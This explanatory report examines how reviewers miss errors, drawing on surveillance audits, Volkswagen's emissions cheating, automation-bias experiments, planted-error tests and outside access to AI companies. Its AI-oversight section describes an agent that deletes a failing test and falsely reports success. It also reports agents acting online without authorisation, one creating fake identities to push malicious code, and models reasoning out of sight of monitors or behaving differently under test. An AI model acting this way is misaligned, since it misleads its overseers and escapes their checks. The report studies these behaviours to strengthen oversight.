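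The 209 errors were in 29 applications that the auditors chose by judgement, not at random, so the error rate may not hold for the 3,399 applications on US persons that the FBI counted over the same five years. The Inspector General also did not judge which errors mattered. The Justice Department, which had filed the applications, did so and concluded that none of the errors undermined a finding of probable cause. The audit is therefore strong evidence that false statements got past the court, but weak evidence about how often the court authorised surveillance that it should have refused. It is also evidence that the FBI's supervisors failed to recognise errors when they had the files in front of them, a problem that fuller files would not have fixed.

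### Volkswagen's emissions software

Even with direct access to the thing under review, a reviewer can miss problems if the reviewed party knows what the test will be. American regulators tested Volkswagen cars directly, and the cars passed because their software detected the test and lowered emissions while it ran.

The California Air Resources Board's September 2015 statement, *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, reports that software in about 482,000 diesel cars sold in the United States since 2008 detected when a car was undergoing an official emissions test and switched the pollution controls fully on only for the test. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The software used the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure, according to the violation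 notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. The official test had a visibility of zero for this violation, and a more careful technician would not have helped, because the car really was clean during the test.

Outsiders found the discrepancy by driving the cars. A nonprofit, the International Council on Clean Transportation, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure emissions on ordinary roads. The engineers fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them on five routes in California (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014, *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*). One car exceeded the limit by a factor of 15 to 35, and another by a factor of 5 to 20. In the state regulator's laboratory, both of these cars had emitted roughly half the permitted level or less. The third car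 generally stayed within the limit on the road but exceeded it about tenfold on hilly rural routes. The engineers had found no fault codes in any of the cars beforehand, so a simple breakdown was an unlikely explanation.

Later slides from the same team, CAFEE (2019), identify the two worst cars as a Volkswagen Jetta and a Volkswagen Passat, and the third as a BMW X5. They give the project's funding as about $69,000. The engineers needed only a car and the freedom to choose where to drive it, with no documents or cooperation from Volkswagen.

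The road tests did not reveal the software, though, and Thompson and colleagues confined their conclusions to the three cars. Regulators took up the question and demanded an explanation, and Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, more than a year after the engineers' report. Exposing it took both the outsiders' better evidence and the regulators' power to get an answer. The cars had been on sale for years by then, and the team said in its slides that luck played a major part, so no one should rely on this kind of discovery happening by itself.

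### Summary, log and system

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks in many steps using software tools. Its reviewer may see anything from a short report to the agent itself, and how much the reviewer can tell depends heavily on which evidence they get. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines "monitorability" as the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing from its actions, outputs and other available evidence.

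Suppose a company asks an agent to repair a payroll program. The agent deletes the one failing test, then reports that it has fixed the fault and that the program passes all its tests.

| What the reviewer sees | What the reviewer can find | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own summary | Claims that are implausible or inconsistent | The deletion |
| The full action log | The deletion | Why the agent did it, and whether it would do it elsewhere |
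| The log and the model's written reasoning | Possibly the plan behind the deletion | Any reasoning that the model did not write down |
| The system itself, with freedom to run it | How often the agent deletes tests across many similar tasks | Behaviour that appears only outside tests |

A reviewer who reads a summary is, like the surveillance judge, relying on an account prepared by the party that wants approval. Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop depends on what the human is shown*, argues that approvers therefore need context that does not come from the agent. His example is an AISI test from July 2026, in which agents had open internet access and some safety filters were off. AISI ran one challenge 122 times, and in 10 of those runs an agent did something online that nobody had authorised. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and created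 fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. A human reviewer caught the attempt. The fake identities make Neely's requirement harder to meet, because a second opinion is not independent if the agent wrote it too. Both the context and the log have to come through a channel that the agent can't write to.

A full log solves much of the problem of selective reporting but is often too long for a person to read. Developers now commonly use one AI model to monitor another, as AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains. The monitor reads the agent's actions and its chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by Tomek Korbak and many co-authors, recommended monitoring this text because it can reveal an intention to misbehave. The paper also warned that the method misses some misbehaviour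 and might not remain possible.

There are now signs that reviewers can see less of how a model reasons. In tests for AISI's December 2026 report, researchers gave models mathematics problems to solve without writing down any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, while earlier models had managed only problems that would take about 6 minutes, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). The AISI report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some of them faster than the researchers had expected.

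This result shows what a model can do without visible reasoning, but it is little evidence of how often models leave out important reasoning in ordinary work. Still, if a task is easy enough for the model to do without writing out its reasoning, the absence of a bad plan in the chain of thought is weak evidence that there was none. The reviewer can still see the deleted test in the log of the agent's actions, but is less likely to learn why the agent deleted it or to stop the agent beforehand.

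AISI had expected something like this. Its *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* introduces a May 2026 report based partly on 25 expert interviews, and divides oversight into auditing models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards. Reading the reasoning text can help with all three, so losing it would weaken oversight even if reviewers kept every other kind of access.

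### What outside evaluators have received

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the finished model, shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) describes three problems this can miss. A model may do harm inside the company long before release. The danger may lie in the company's procedures, for example if its monitors do not cover every use of a model. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently than it would elsewhere, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests, although nobody needs to have programmed the model to do so.

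Apollo's business is evaluating models, and it has been moving towards work inside AI companies, so it stands to benefit if this argument is accepted. The point about timing still holds, because a test of the finished model comes too late to prevent harm during development. Such a test also cannot show what the company monitors. In October 2026 the evaluator METR reported that an outside test had found gaps in one company's monitoring.

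Access has widened since September 2026, when the leaders of several frontier companies promised outside evaluators access like that of employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun work on these terms and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic says it can't release everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Evaluators are supposed to see that material and publish reasoned conclusions from it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the team's six members have company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

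OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but argued that the terms fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman had pledged in September. Apollo has since complained that OpenAI narrowed its four-month pilot, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo was to examine whether OpenAI's models might act against users and whether safeguards would detect it, but may now be unable to answer either question.

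It is too early to say whether wider access has led evaluators to find more. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) distinguishes access from evidence in its title. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify each safety claim a developer makes. One advantage is that the results show where access was missing, because evaluators can list a claim they had no means of testing as undetermined. A general report might say only that they found no problem.

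### Measuring access

The surveillance court, the road tests and the AI evaluations suggest three quantities to record and one experiment to run, none of which requires outsiders to publish confidential material.

Coverage is the easiest to overstate, because it is a share of errors and a company usually knows only what share of tasks it checks. Suppose a company's agents carry out 10,000 tasks, and its monitors see the 9,000 done for customers but not the 1,000 done for its own staff. The company can truthfully report that it monitors 90% of tasks, but if 100 of the 200 errors are in the internal tasks, coverage is only 50%. To find this out, someone has to check a sample of the unmonitored tasks. Until then, the company can publish the share of tasks it monitors and list the kinds it doesn't monitor, such as internal use or training runs.

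The reviewer's requests for information give a more direct measure of cooperation:

timely access = requests met in full before the decision ÷ all requests made

If an evaluator makes 40 requests and the company meets 28 before releasing the model, meets 6 afterwards and refuses 6, timely access is 70%. Counting the 6 answered after release would raise it to 85%, but those answers came too late to affect the release. The typical delay is also worth reporting, with refused requests counted as still waiting, because an average over answered requests alone would improve whenever the company refused the slow ones. The main weakness of this measure is that evaluators may stop asking for things they don't expect to get. They can guard against that by writing down what they need for each conclusion before negotiating access.

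A company could answer every request promptly and still choose what the evaluator sees. So it also helps to know how many of the evaluator's findings rest on other evidence:

independent evidence share = findings based on evidence the reviewed party did not select ÷ all findings

The road tests would score 100%, because the engineers chose the routes and took the measurements. A surveillance judge who relied on the application alone would score zero. The Woods File audit falls in between, because the auditors chose the applications but FBI agents had compiled the files. For AI, ten logs would count as independent evidence if the evaluator drew them at random from the full set, but not if the company picked them. The denominator should include reassuring findings as well as critical ones. A company has little reason to select evidence against itself, so its selection is most likely to distort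 the reassuring findings.

These three measures describe the conditions of a review. To find out how much better access would improve detection, an organisation can run a paired test, in which reviewers judge the same cases from the summary and from the full record. It needs a set of cases with a reference judgement, including sound ones. For each case, one randomly chosen reviewer gets the summary and another gets the full record, so that nobody remembers the case from an earlier reading. Suppose the set includes 200 wrong decisions, with these results:

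| | Flagged from the full record | Missed from the full record | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged from the summary | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Missed from the summary | 55 | 85 | 140 |
| Total | 105 | 95 | 200 |

Detection rises from 30% with the summary to 52.5% with the full record, a gain of 22.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 15 to 30). The 10 errors that reviewers caught only from the summary may reflect chance differences between reviewers, or a long record may have obscured something that was obvious in the summary. Reviewers with more to read may also find more to object to in the sound cases. If false flags rise along with detection, some of the gain may come from a greater readiness to reject.

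Reviewers who get an hour with the full record in the test but five minutes at work will catch fewer errors at work than the test suggests. Running the test once with the normal time limit and once with ample time separates the effect of limited access from the effect of limited time. If the full record helps only when reviewers have ample time, giving them access without more time will help little.

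## Why reviewers miss errors that are in front of them

Reviewers can have the whole file open and still approve a wrong decision. They may not notice anything wrong, or they may notice something odd and decide it isn't worth an objection. The log records an approval either way, but better training would mainly help with one of these failures. Signal detection theory distinguishes them using the detection rate and the false-flag rate.

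### Sensitivity and threshold

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory to people who oversee AI. It describes how well an overseer detects errors in terms of sensitivity and response bias, which is how readily the overseer objects.

The theory assumes that every output arouses some amount of suspicion in the reviewer. Wrong outputs arouse more on average, but the two kinds overlap, because some sound decisions look odd and some bad ones look fine. The reviewer objects when suspicion passes a cut-off. Two numbers describe the result:

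sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

threshold: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the detection rate, and F is the false-flag rate, the share of correct outputs that the reviewer rejects. The function z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance in standard deviations between the average suspicion aroused by wrong outputs and by correct ones. When d′ is 0, the reviewer rejects wrong and correct outputs equally often. This is rubber-stamping, approval that does not depend on whether the output is sound, and it can happen even when the reviewer rejects many outputs. The threshold c is 0 when the cut-off lies midway between the two averages, and positive when the reviewer needs more suspicion than that to object.

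The reviewer in the running example caught 60 of 200 errors and rejected 60 of 9,800 right decisions. H is therefore 0.30, with a z of −0.52, and F is 0.0061, with a z of −2.51. That gives a c of about 1.5 and a d′ of about 2.0, which means that a wrong decision picked at random looks more suspicious to this reviewer than a right one about 92% of the time. The reviewer can tell wrong decisions from right ones quite well but objects only to the most glaring cases.

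A poor file distorts both d′ and c. If only 120 of the 200 errors left a trace in the file, H for the visible errors is 0.50, so d′ is 2.5 and c is 1.25. Counting the invisible errors made the reviewer look less able and more reluctant to flag errors. The formulas also assume bell curves of equal width, and they give no finite result when a rate is exactly 0% or 100%. The usual repair is to add half a case to each count and one to each total.

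### What each remedy changes

To double this reviewer's detection rate to 60%, the organisation could persuade the reviewer to object more readily, or it could make wrong decisions easier to tell from right ones.

| | Errors caught | False flags | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 60 | 60 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Lower threshold, same sensitivity | 120 | about 410 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| Higher sensitivity, same false-flag rate | 120 | 60 | 2.8 | 1.1 |

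(The threshold c falls in the last row because it is measured from the midpoint between the two averages, which has moved.)

Lowering the threshold is often easier, but here it adds about 350 false flags. The increase is far larger for a reviewer who can barely tell good from bad. With a d′ of 0.5, raising detection from 30% to 60% would raise the false-flag rate from 15% to 40%.

Sensitivity depends on what reviewers can notice. Gaube and colleagues list the common obstacles to noticing errors: badly designed interfaces, poorly presented cues, too little time, and insufficient attention, motivation or training. The threshold for objecting depends more on how much trouble an objection causes the reviewer, such as an extra form, a supervisor's signature or an annoyed client. Gujarat's pollution auditors are the extreme case of a high threshold. They could measure smoke accurately but had clients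 to please.

The theory also helps explain why a common warning fails. Telling reviewers how accurate an AI is overall can't help them pick out its errors, because the figure is the same for every case. It can only make them more or less willing to object. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, 2026) discusses a controlled study of 272 participants that compared five ways of communicating an AI's performance. Stating its overall accuracy did not improve decisions. Decisions did improve when participants saw how the AI had done on earlier cases like the current one, especially when it was wrong but confident. That record differs from case to case, so it can raise sensitivity. The participants did not report understanding the system any better, so a survey asking reviewers whether they understood the AI might have missed the improvement.

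### Rare errors and long shifts

Some reluctance to object is reasonable when errors are rare. For a reviewer who wants to keep the total cost of mistakes as low as possible, the best threshold is

best c = (1 ÷ d′) × ln[(right outputs ÷ wrong outputs) × (cost of a false flag ÷ cost of a miss)]

Suppose a reviewer has a d′ of 2.0 and a miss is as bad as a false flag. If half of the outputs are wrong, the best c is 0 and the reviewer catches 84% of the errors. If 2% are wrong, the best c is just under 2 and the reviewer catches only about 17%. The reviewer is equally able and acts sensibly in both cases. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false flag, the best c at a 2% error rate falls to 0.8, and the reviewer catches about 115 of the 200 errors and raises about 360 false flags. The reviewer in the running example acts as though a miss were about two and a half times as bad as a false flag.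 That ratio may be fine for misrouted letters, but it is too low for missed tumours.

In experiments, people miss more targets as the targets become rarer, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures resembling baggage scans. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Wolfe's group later traced the effect mainly to people needing stronger evidence before reporting a target, rather than to people becoming worse at telling targets from other objects.

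This makes detection rates hard to carry from the laboratory to the workplace. Most experiments on people supervising AI use an error rate of 10% or much more, because at 2% a participant who reviewed 50 cases would meet only one error. The low-prevalence effect suggests that the same people would catch a smaller share at work. (Planting known errors in real work has a related side effect, since it raises the error rate that reviewers experience.)

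Reviewers also miss more errors during long shifts. In a 1948 experiment, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move round a dial in regular steps and report the occasional double step. They missed roughly 15% of the double steps in the first half-hour and more than 25% in the second. Researchers still disagree about how much of this kind of decline comes from lost sensitivity and how much from a rising threshold for reporting. The difference matters because a reminder to speak up might lower a reviewer's threshold but will not help a reviewer who has stopped looking.

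### When the machine's answer displaces a right one

Reviewers of AI also have reason to hold back because the AI is often better at the task than they are. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* describes a hypothetical AI that diagnoses 90% of patients correctly, overseen by doctors who are right 80% of the time. If each diagnosis is a yes or a no, and the doctors' mistakes are independent of the AI's, doctor and AI will disagree on 26 patients in every 100. The AI will be right in 18 of those cases and the doctor in 8. A doctor with no other information should therefore defer to the AI every time, letting through all 8 errors that the doctor had correctly identified. To do better, the doctor needs some sign of when their own diagnosis is more likely to be right than the AI's.

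Reviewers can also defer to an AI too much, which is called automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were right, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

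| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The inexperienced radiologists departed from about 20% of the right suggestions and corrected about 20% of the wrong ones. Their sensitivity (d′) may still have been a little above zero, because some may have rejected a wrong suggestion and then chosen another wrong rating. The very experienced group did better, with a d′ of at least 0.8, but still misjudged most of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions. The figures do not show how the radiologists would have done without suggestions, so the gap in accuracy between right and wrong suggestions may partly reflect help from the right ones, not harm from the wrong ones.

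Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) did measure unaided performance in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. They asked 48 physicians, 18 of them final-year medical students, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The participants read that the AI advising them had been 96% accurate in validation, but the researchers had arranged for its advice to be right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten.

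Half of the participants saw the advice before answering. The others had to answer first and could revise their answer after seeing the advice. This technique, called cognitive forcing, is supposed to make people think for themselves before the machine influences them, and Schlicker and colleagues predicted that it would help.

Participants' accuracy with the AI fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Their unaided first answers did not get significantly worse, so some participants must have switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one. This also makes tiredness an unlikely explanation, although the blocks always came in the same order.

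All the advice in the last block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so accuracy in that block is also the detection rate. Participants who saw the advice first caught 65% of the errors. Those who answered first caught 52%, and guessing would have caught 50%. With 24 people in each group, a rough 95% confidence interval for the effect of answering first runs from 27 points worse to 2 points better. There is no sign here that answering first helped, but the result is too uncertain to conclude that it does harm.

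Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants doubted themselves before they doubted the AI. Participants' confidence in their unaided answers fell during the experiment, although their accuracy did not, and it fell before their trust in the AI did. Such self-doubt would be a natural reaction to the 96% figure, since anyone who believed it would take most disagreements with the AI as a sign of their own mistake. Only 6 of the 48 participants mentioned declining reliability unprompted, and 18 did when asked directly whether the system had changed.

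In the first block, participants had the opposite problem: they rejected correct advice. The AI was right about nine of the ten recordings, so they would have scored 90% by always agreeing with it, but they scored 81%. They must have rejected about 10% of the correct advice if they always missed the AI's one error, and about 21% if they always caught it. They had trouble telling which advice to reject, and were not especially reluctant to object. A general instruction to be more sceptical would probably have helped them in the last block but led to more wrong answers in the first.

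The experiment is limited because participants had no patient to examine and few other facts to go on, and because an AI rarely goes from 90% right to always wrong within 40 cases. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that something was broken. They can't say how much that mismatch contributed to the result.

### Errors that were easy to see

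In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) used an error that should have been easy to see. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with five answers, a list stating whether each answer was correct, and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. The mark was too harsh in one version, where four answers were correct and the fair mark was 8, and too lenient in the other, where one answer was correct and the fair mark was 2. Teachers were randomly assigned to read that either a colleague or an AI had given the 5.

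When the suggested mark was too harsh, teachers ended up an average of 1.38 points from the fair mark if they thought the suggestion came from a colleague and 1.58 points if they thought it came from an AI. Adjusting for the teachers' characteristics widens the difference to 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50), so the AI label made the remaining error about 22% larger. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference, though that estimate is much less precise.

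Both groups had the same list, so the label most likely made teachers less willing to object, although it may also have led some to read less carefully. But the label was not the main problem. The suggested mark was three points out, and teachers left roughly half of that error in place even when they thought a colleague had made it. Some of the remaining error may be ordinary disagreement about marking, which can't be ruled out because no group marked the exercise without a suggestion.

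It is less clear why the label mattered. Goulas and colleagues' statistical analysis suggests that teachers let a harsh mark stand when they thought the AI was competent. But the teachers gave their opinions of the grader after choosing a mark, and on average they rated the AI as less able than the colleague. The label's effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or were confident with technology. The differences between these groups and other teachers are uncertain, but they don't support the idea that technically confident staff make better overseers.

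Reviewers can also reject many recommendations without stopping the harmful ones. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, a report for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy. Each chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of applicants. One group decided alone. Another received recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The researchers told the third group that relying on this AI might lead them to discriminate.

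The professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one, but followed neither very closely. According to the team's conference paper on the experiment, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, participants chose the first applicant in a pair only about 55% of the time even when the AI graded that applicant two points higher. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion, a tendency to disregard a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. Yet the generic AI changed the outcome. Professionals deciding alone favoured women, those with the fair AI favoured neither sex, and those with the generic AI favoured men.

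A log of this experiment would show a high override rate, which might pass for vigilance. If the error to catch is a discriminatory recommendation, though, the reviewers' sensitivity looks close to zero. (Many of the generic AI's recommendations had nothing to do with gender or nationality, so the equal rates of following are only indirect evidence for this. The shift against women is more direct.)

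The professionals could see how the AI had graded each applicant's gender and nationality, because the screen displayed it. But they had a financial reason to go along with the AI. Their pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had performed in a task or repaid a loan, and most would have earned more by always following either AI. In interviews afterwards, participants said they put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override. Sterz and colleagues' condition of fitting intentions was therefore not met. An employer that wants staff to stop discriminatory recommendations has to tell them that these count as errors, and stop rewarding them for letting the errors through.

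### Screeners who corrected a faulty score

The best evidence that people can catch an AI's errors on the job comes from a software fault at a child-welfare hotline. In August 2016 the hotline, in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began showing its call screeners a risk score from 1 to 20 for each reported family. Screeners decide whether to send a social worker to investigate. The fault fed wrong inputs into the score, often zeros in place of records, so some scores were too low or too high. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later calculated the scores the tool should have shown and compared them with the screeners' decisions.

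The screeners did use the tool. Their overall rate of investigation stayed at about 45%, but they investigated more high-risk cases than before and fewer low-risk ones. They did not follow the tool blindly. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the others. Social workers then opened a case for more than half of the families they visited whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others, which suggests that the screeners had picked the right cases to investigate.

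If an investigation counts as the screener's alarm, those two rates give a d′ of about 0.8 and a c of about 0.1. That sensitivity is modest and far below the running example's 2.0, though not all of the 30% are false flags, because a correctly scored family may also need a visit. The threshold stands out more, because it shows that these screeners were quite willing to act against a middling score.

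Screeners were less good at spotting scores that were too high. The tool labelled some high-scoring cases as mandatory, and screeners needed a supervisor's approval to turn down a case with this label. They turned down 43% of the cases wrongly labelled mandatory, compared with 34% of all cases with the label. The difference is in the right direction but small. Having to ask a supervisor may have discouraged some objections, and investigating a family unnecessarily may have seemed a safer mistake than leaving a child in danger.

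De-Arteaga and colleagues could only analyse records after the fact, and most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones. Their reference judgement was the same tool's output with corrected inputs, which can itself be wrong about a child. The screeners also need not have suspected the score, because a caller's account of a child in danger would have prompted an investigation whatever the score. That protects the child just as well, but the fault remains in the tool and could affect the next family. De-Arteaga and colleagues think screeners might have noticed the fault if the tool had displayed its inputs, but they also see a risk that screeners would have trusted that display and stopped looking at the original records.

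The screeners' working conditions differed from those in the experiments in several ways:

| Reviewers | What they could check the AI against | What they knew about the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Heart-sound physicians | The same recording that the AI was supposed to have classified | It was 96% accurate in validation |
| Greek teachers | A list of right and wrong answers | Only that an AI had given the mark |
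| Hiring and lending professionals | The same facts about applicants that the AI used | Whether it took gender and nationality into account |
| Child-welfare screeners | The phone call and the county's full records | Its score was one factor among several |

The screeners had information that the score lacked. When a physician disagreed with the AI about a heart sound, both had supposedly judged the same recording, and the physician had no particular reason to think the error was the AI's. A screener who had just heard an alarming call did have reason to think the score was wrong. The doctors in In-Mind's example may have needed that kind of information to tell which disagreements to trust.

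The teachers had a list that settled the matter and still left about half of the error uncorrected, so more evidence is not enough by itself. The screeners also had discretion, because the county did not expect them to follow the score in every case. A teacher with a finished mark, or a referee with a finished ruling, instead has to undo something that already looks complete. These comparisons can only suggest causes, because the studies differ in almost everything else, including the difficulty of the task and the consequences of a mistake. To find out which condition matters, researchers would have to change one at a time, for example by giving all reviewers the same file but showing some a finished recommendation and others only a score.

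The screeners also had the advantage of having learned to make these decisions from the raw records before there was a score to look at. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether staff who start after a tool arrives will do as well. An organisation could begin to answer that by calculating detection rates separately for reviewers who once did the job without the AI and those who never have.

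## Testing reviewers with planted errors

Researchers could calculate how much error got past the heart-sound physicians and the Greek teachers because the researchers had put the errors there. An organisation can test its own reviewers the same way, by adding known errors, called planted errors, to their normal work and recording whether the reviewers flag them. This gives it the total number of errors, which ordinary logs lack.

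### Running a test

To test Nevada's unemployment referees, for example, the state agency would first list the kinds of error its AI drafting tool makes, such as citing the wrong law or overlooking a document. Rejected drafts and successful appeals would supply more examples, but only of errors that somebody noticed, so the list also needs some that could easily go unnoticed. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) tested AI reviewers by planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers, working from published checklists. His list had 62 categories.

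Next, the agency needs realistic cases. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests feeding reviewers known bad outputs or replaying near misses. That works where reviewers know a case only from its file, but a referee would notice a ruling on a hearing that never took place. The agency would therefore have to change one thing in the draft for a real hearing. The change can easily be too obvious. Litvak had to discard his first set because the AI models found the errors so easily. He made the next set harder by deleting text, such as the sentence explaining how a study had calculated its main measure. All seven errors that no AI system caught were deletions.

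A second expert should confirm that each altered draft is wrong, that the referee could detect the error from the available material, and that the draft contains no other mistakes. The test also needs drafts that experts have confirmed are right. Without them, nobody can calculate a false-flag rate, and a referee who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

The agency then puts the altered drafts into the ordinary queue at random times, spread across referees and shifts. The referees know that tests happen but not when. The agency decides beforehand what counts as a catch, since a referee who returns a draft because of a misspelt name has not caught the wrong law. It records who reviewed each draft, whether they flagged it and why.

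Finally, the agency has to withdraw each planted error before it harms anyone. Someone outside the referees' team keeps a list of the altered drafts, and the software holds back the ruling on each of them, whatever the referee decides. The referee then gets the original draft and rules on that. At the end, the agency checks that it has withdrawn as many errors as it planted.

### How much a score can show

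Suppose referees catch 15 of 50 planted errors. The measured detection rate is 30%, but another 50 errors would probably give a somewhat different figure. A standard way to express this uncertainty is the Wilson interval:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the measured rate, n is the number of planted errors, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.30 and n = 50, the interval runs from about 19% to 44%. Four times as many tests would roughly halve its width, so 60 catches out of 200 gives 24% to 37%.

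A perfect score also leaves the true miss rate uncertain. If referees miss a share m of errors, the chance that they miss none of 30 is (1 − m)³⁰. For a miss rate of 10%, that chance is about 4%, so 30 straight catches can't rule out a true miss rate of nearly 10%. By the usual rule of thumb, the true miss rate after a run with no misses could still be as high as 3 divided by the number of tests, so showing that referees miss fewer than 1% of errors would take about 300 catches in a row.

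These calculations assume that the tests are independent. Fifty copies of the same mistake, or 50 errors shown to one tired referee, would provide much less evidence. Fifty errors are also too few to judge individual referees. If ten referees share them, each gets five, and a referee who normally catches 30% of errors will miss all five about 17% of the time. Reliably distinguishing a referee who catches 30% from one who catches 50% takes about 93 planted errors each.

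### The fictitious medical device

External review bodies are harder to test because the tester usually has no access to their queue and has to pose as a client. Investigators from the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, posed as clients to test the ethics boards that must approve trials of experimental drugs and devices on people. Kutz (2009) described the results to a congressional subcommittee in *Human Subjects Research*.

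The investigators invented a company and a device to help women heal after surgery. The device matched several of the regulator's published examples of devices that pose a significant risk. They wrote a vague research plan using information from the internet, forged a CV and a medical licence for the supposed researcher, and sent the plan to three independent boards.

One board approved the plan unanimously after asking for a consent form in simpler language. Its minutes described the device as "probably very safe". The fake company had claimed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had already cleared the device, and the board did not check the FDA's online database, which had no record of the device. The other two boards asked for details such as the results of the animal tests mentioned in the plan. The investigators could not supply them and withdrew. A member of one of these boards later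 said his board had voted unanimously to reject the plan, which he called the riskiest he had seen there.

The detection rate was 67% (two of three boards), with a 95% interval from 21% to 94%. Because the sample was so small and the investigators had picked boards with lighter paperwork, we can learn almost nothing from the test about how often ethics boards fail. But one failure is enough to prove that a working board, which had approved trials for major drug companies, could approve a risky study based on false claims.

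The boards' performance also depended on the type of error. None of the three questioned the forged CV or licence, even though two noticed at once that the safety evidence was missing. A single detection rate for each board would not have shown this difference.

The investigators also set up a fake ethics board, with a mailbox for an address and advertisements promising "Fast Approval!" They registered it with the Department of Health and Human Services through an online form. The fake company then filed a formal assurance that it would follow research ethics rules, naming the fake board as its reviewer, and the department approved it. The law required the department to consider whether the board was adequate. Three employees handled about 300 registrations and 300 assurances a month, and officials told the investigators that they did not check whether the information was true. The company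 put its assurance number on its website, and staff at one of the boards that turned down the device said that the number had given the company credibility.

A real company then asked the fake board to approve a new clinic for a trial involving invasive surgery. The investigators declined and destroyed the documents. They had planned to attract real researchers. Anyone running such a test needs to decide in advance how to turn real applicants away before a patient is at risk.

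### Journal reviewers and the limits of training

Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) ran a much larger test, reported in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*. They sent 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal, three papers that each contained nine major and five minor planted errors. On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or about 30%.

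After the first paper, one group attended a full day of training, another received a package to study at home, and a third got nothing. The trial's earlier report, *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004), gives the average number of major errors that each group found afterwards:

| | Second paper, 2–3 months after training | Third paper, about 6 months later |
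|---|---|---|
| No training | 2.13 (24%) | 2.71 (30%) |
| Training day | 2.96 (33%) | 3.18 (35%) |
| Home-study package | 3.14 (35%) | 3.37 (37%) |

Trained reviewers found about one more error out of nine than untrained reviewers did. By the third paper the gap was smaller, and it was not statistically significant after adjustment. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, examined ten studies of training for peer reviewers and concluded that training may slightly improve error detection.

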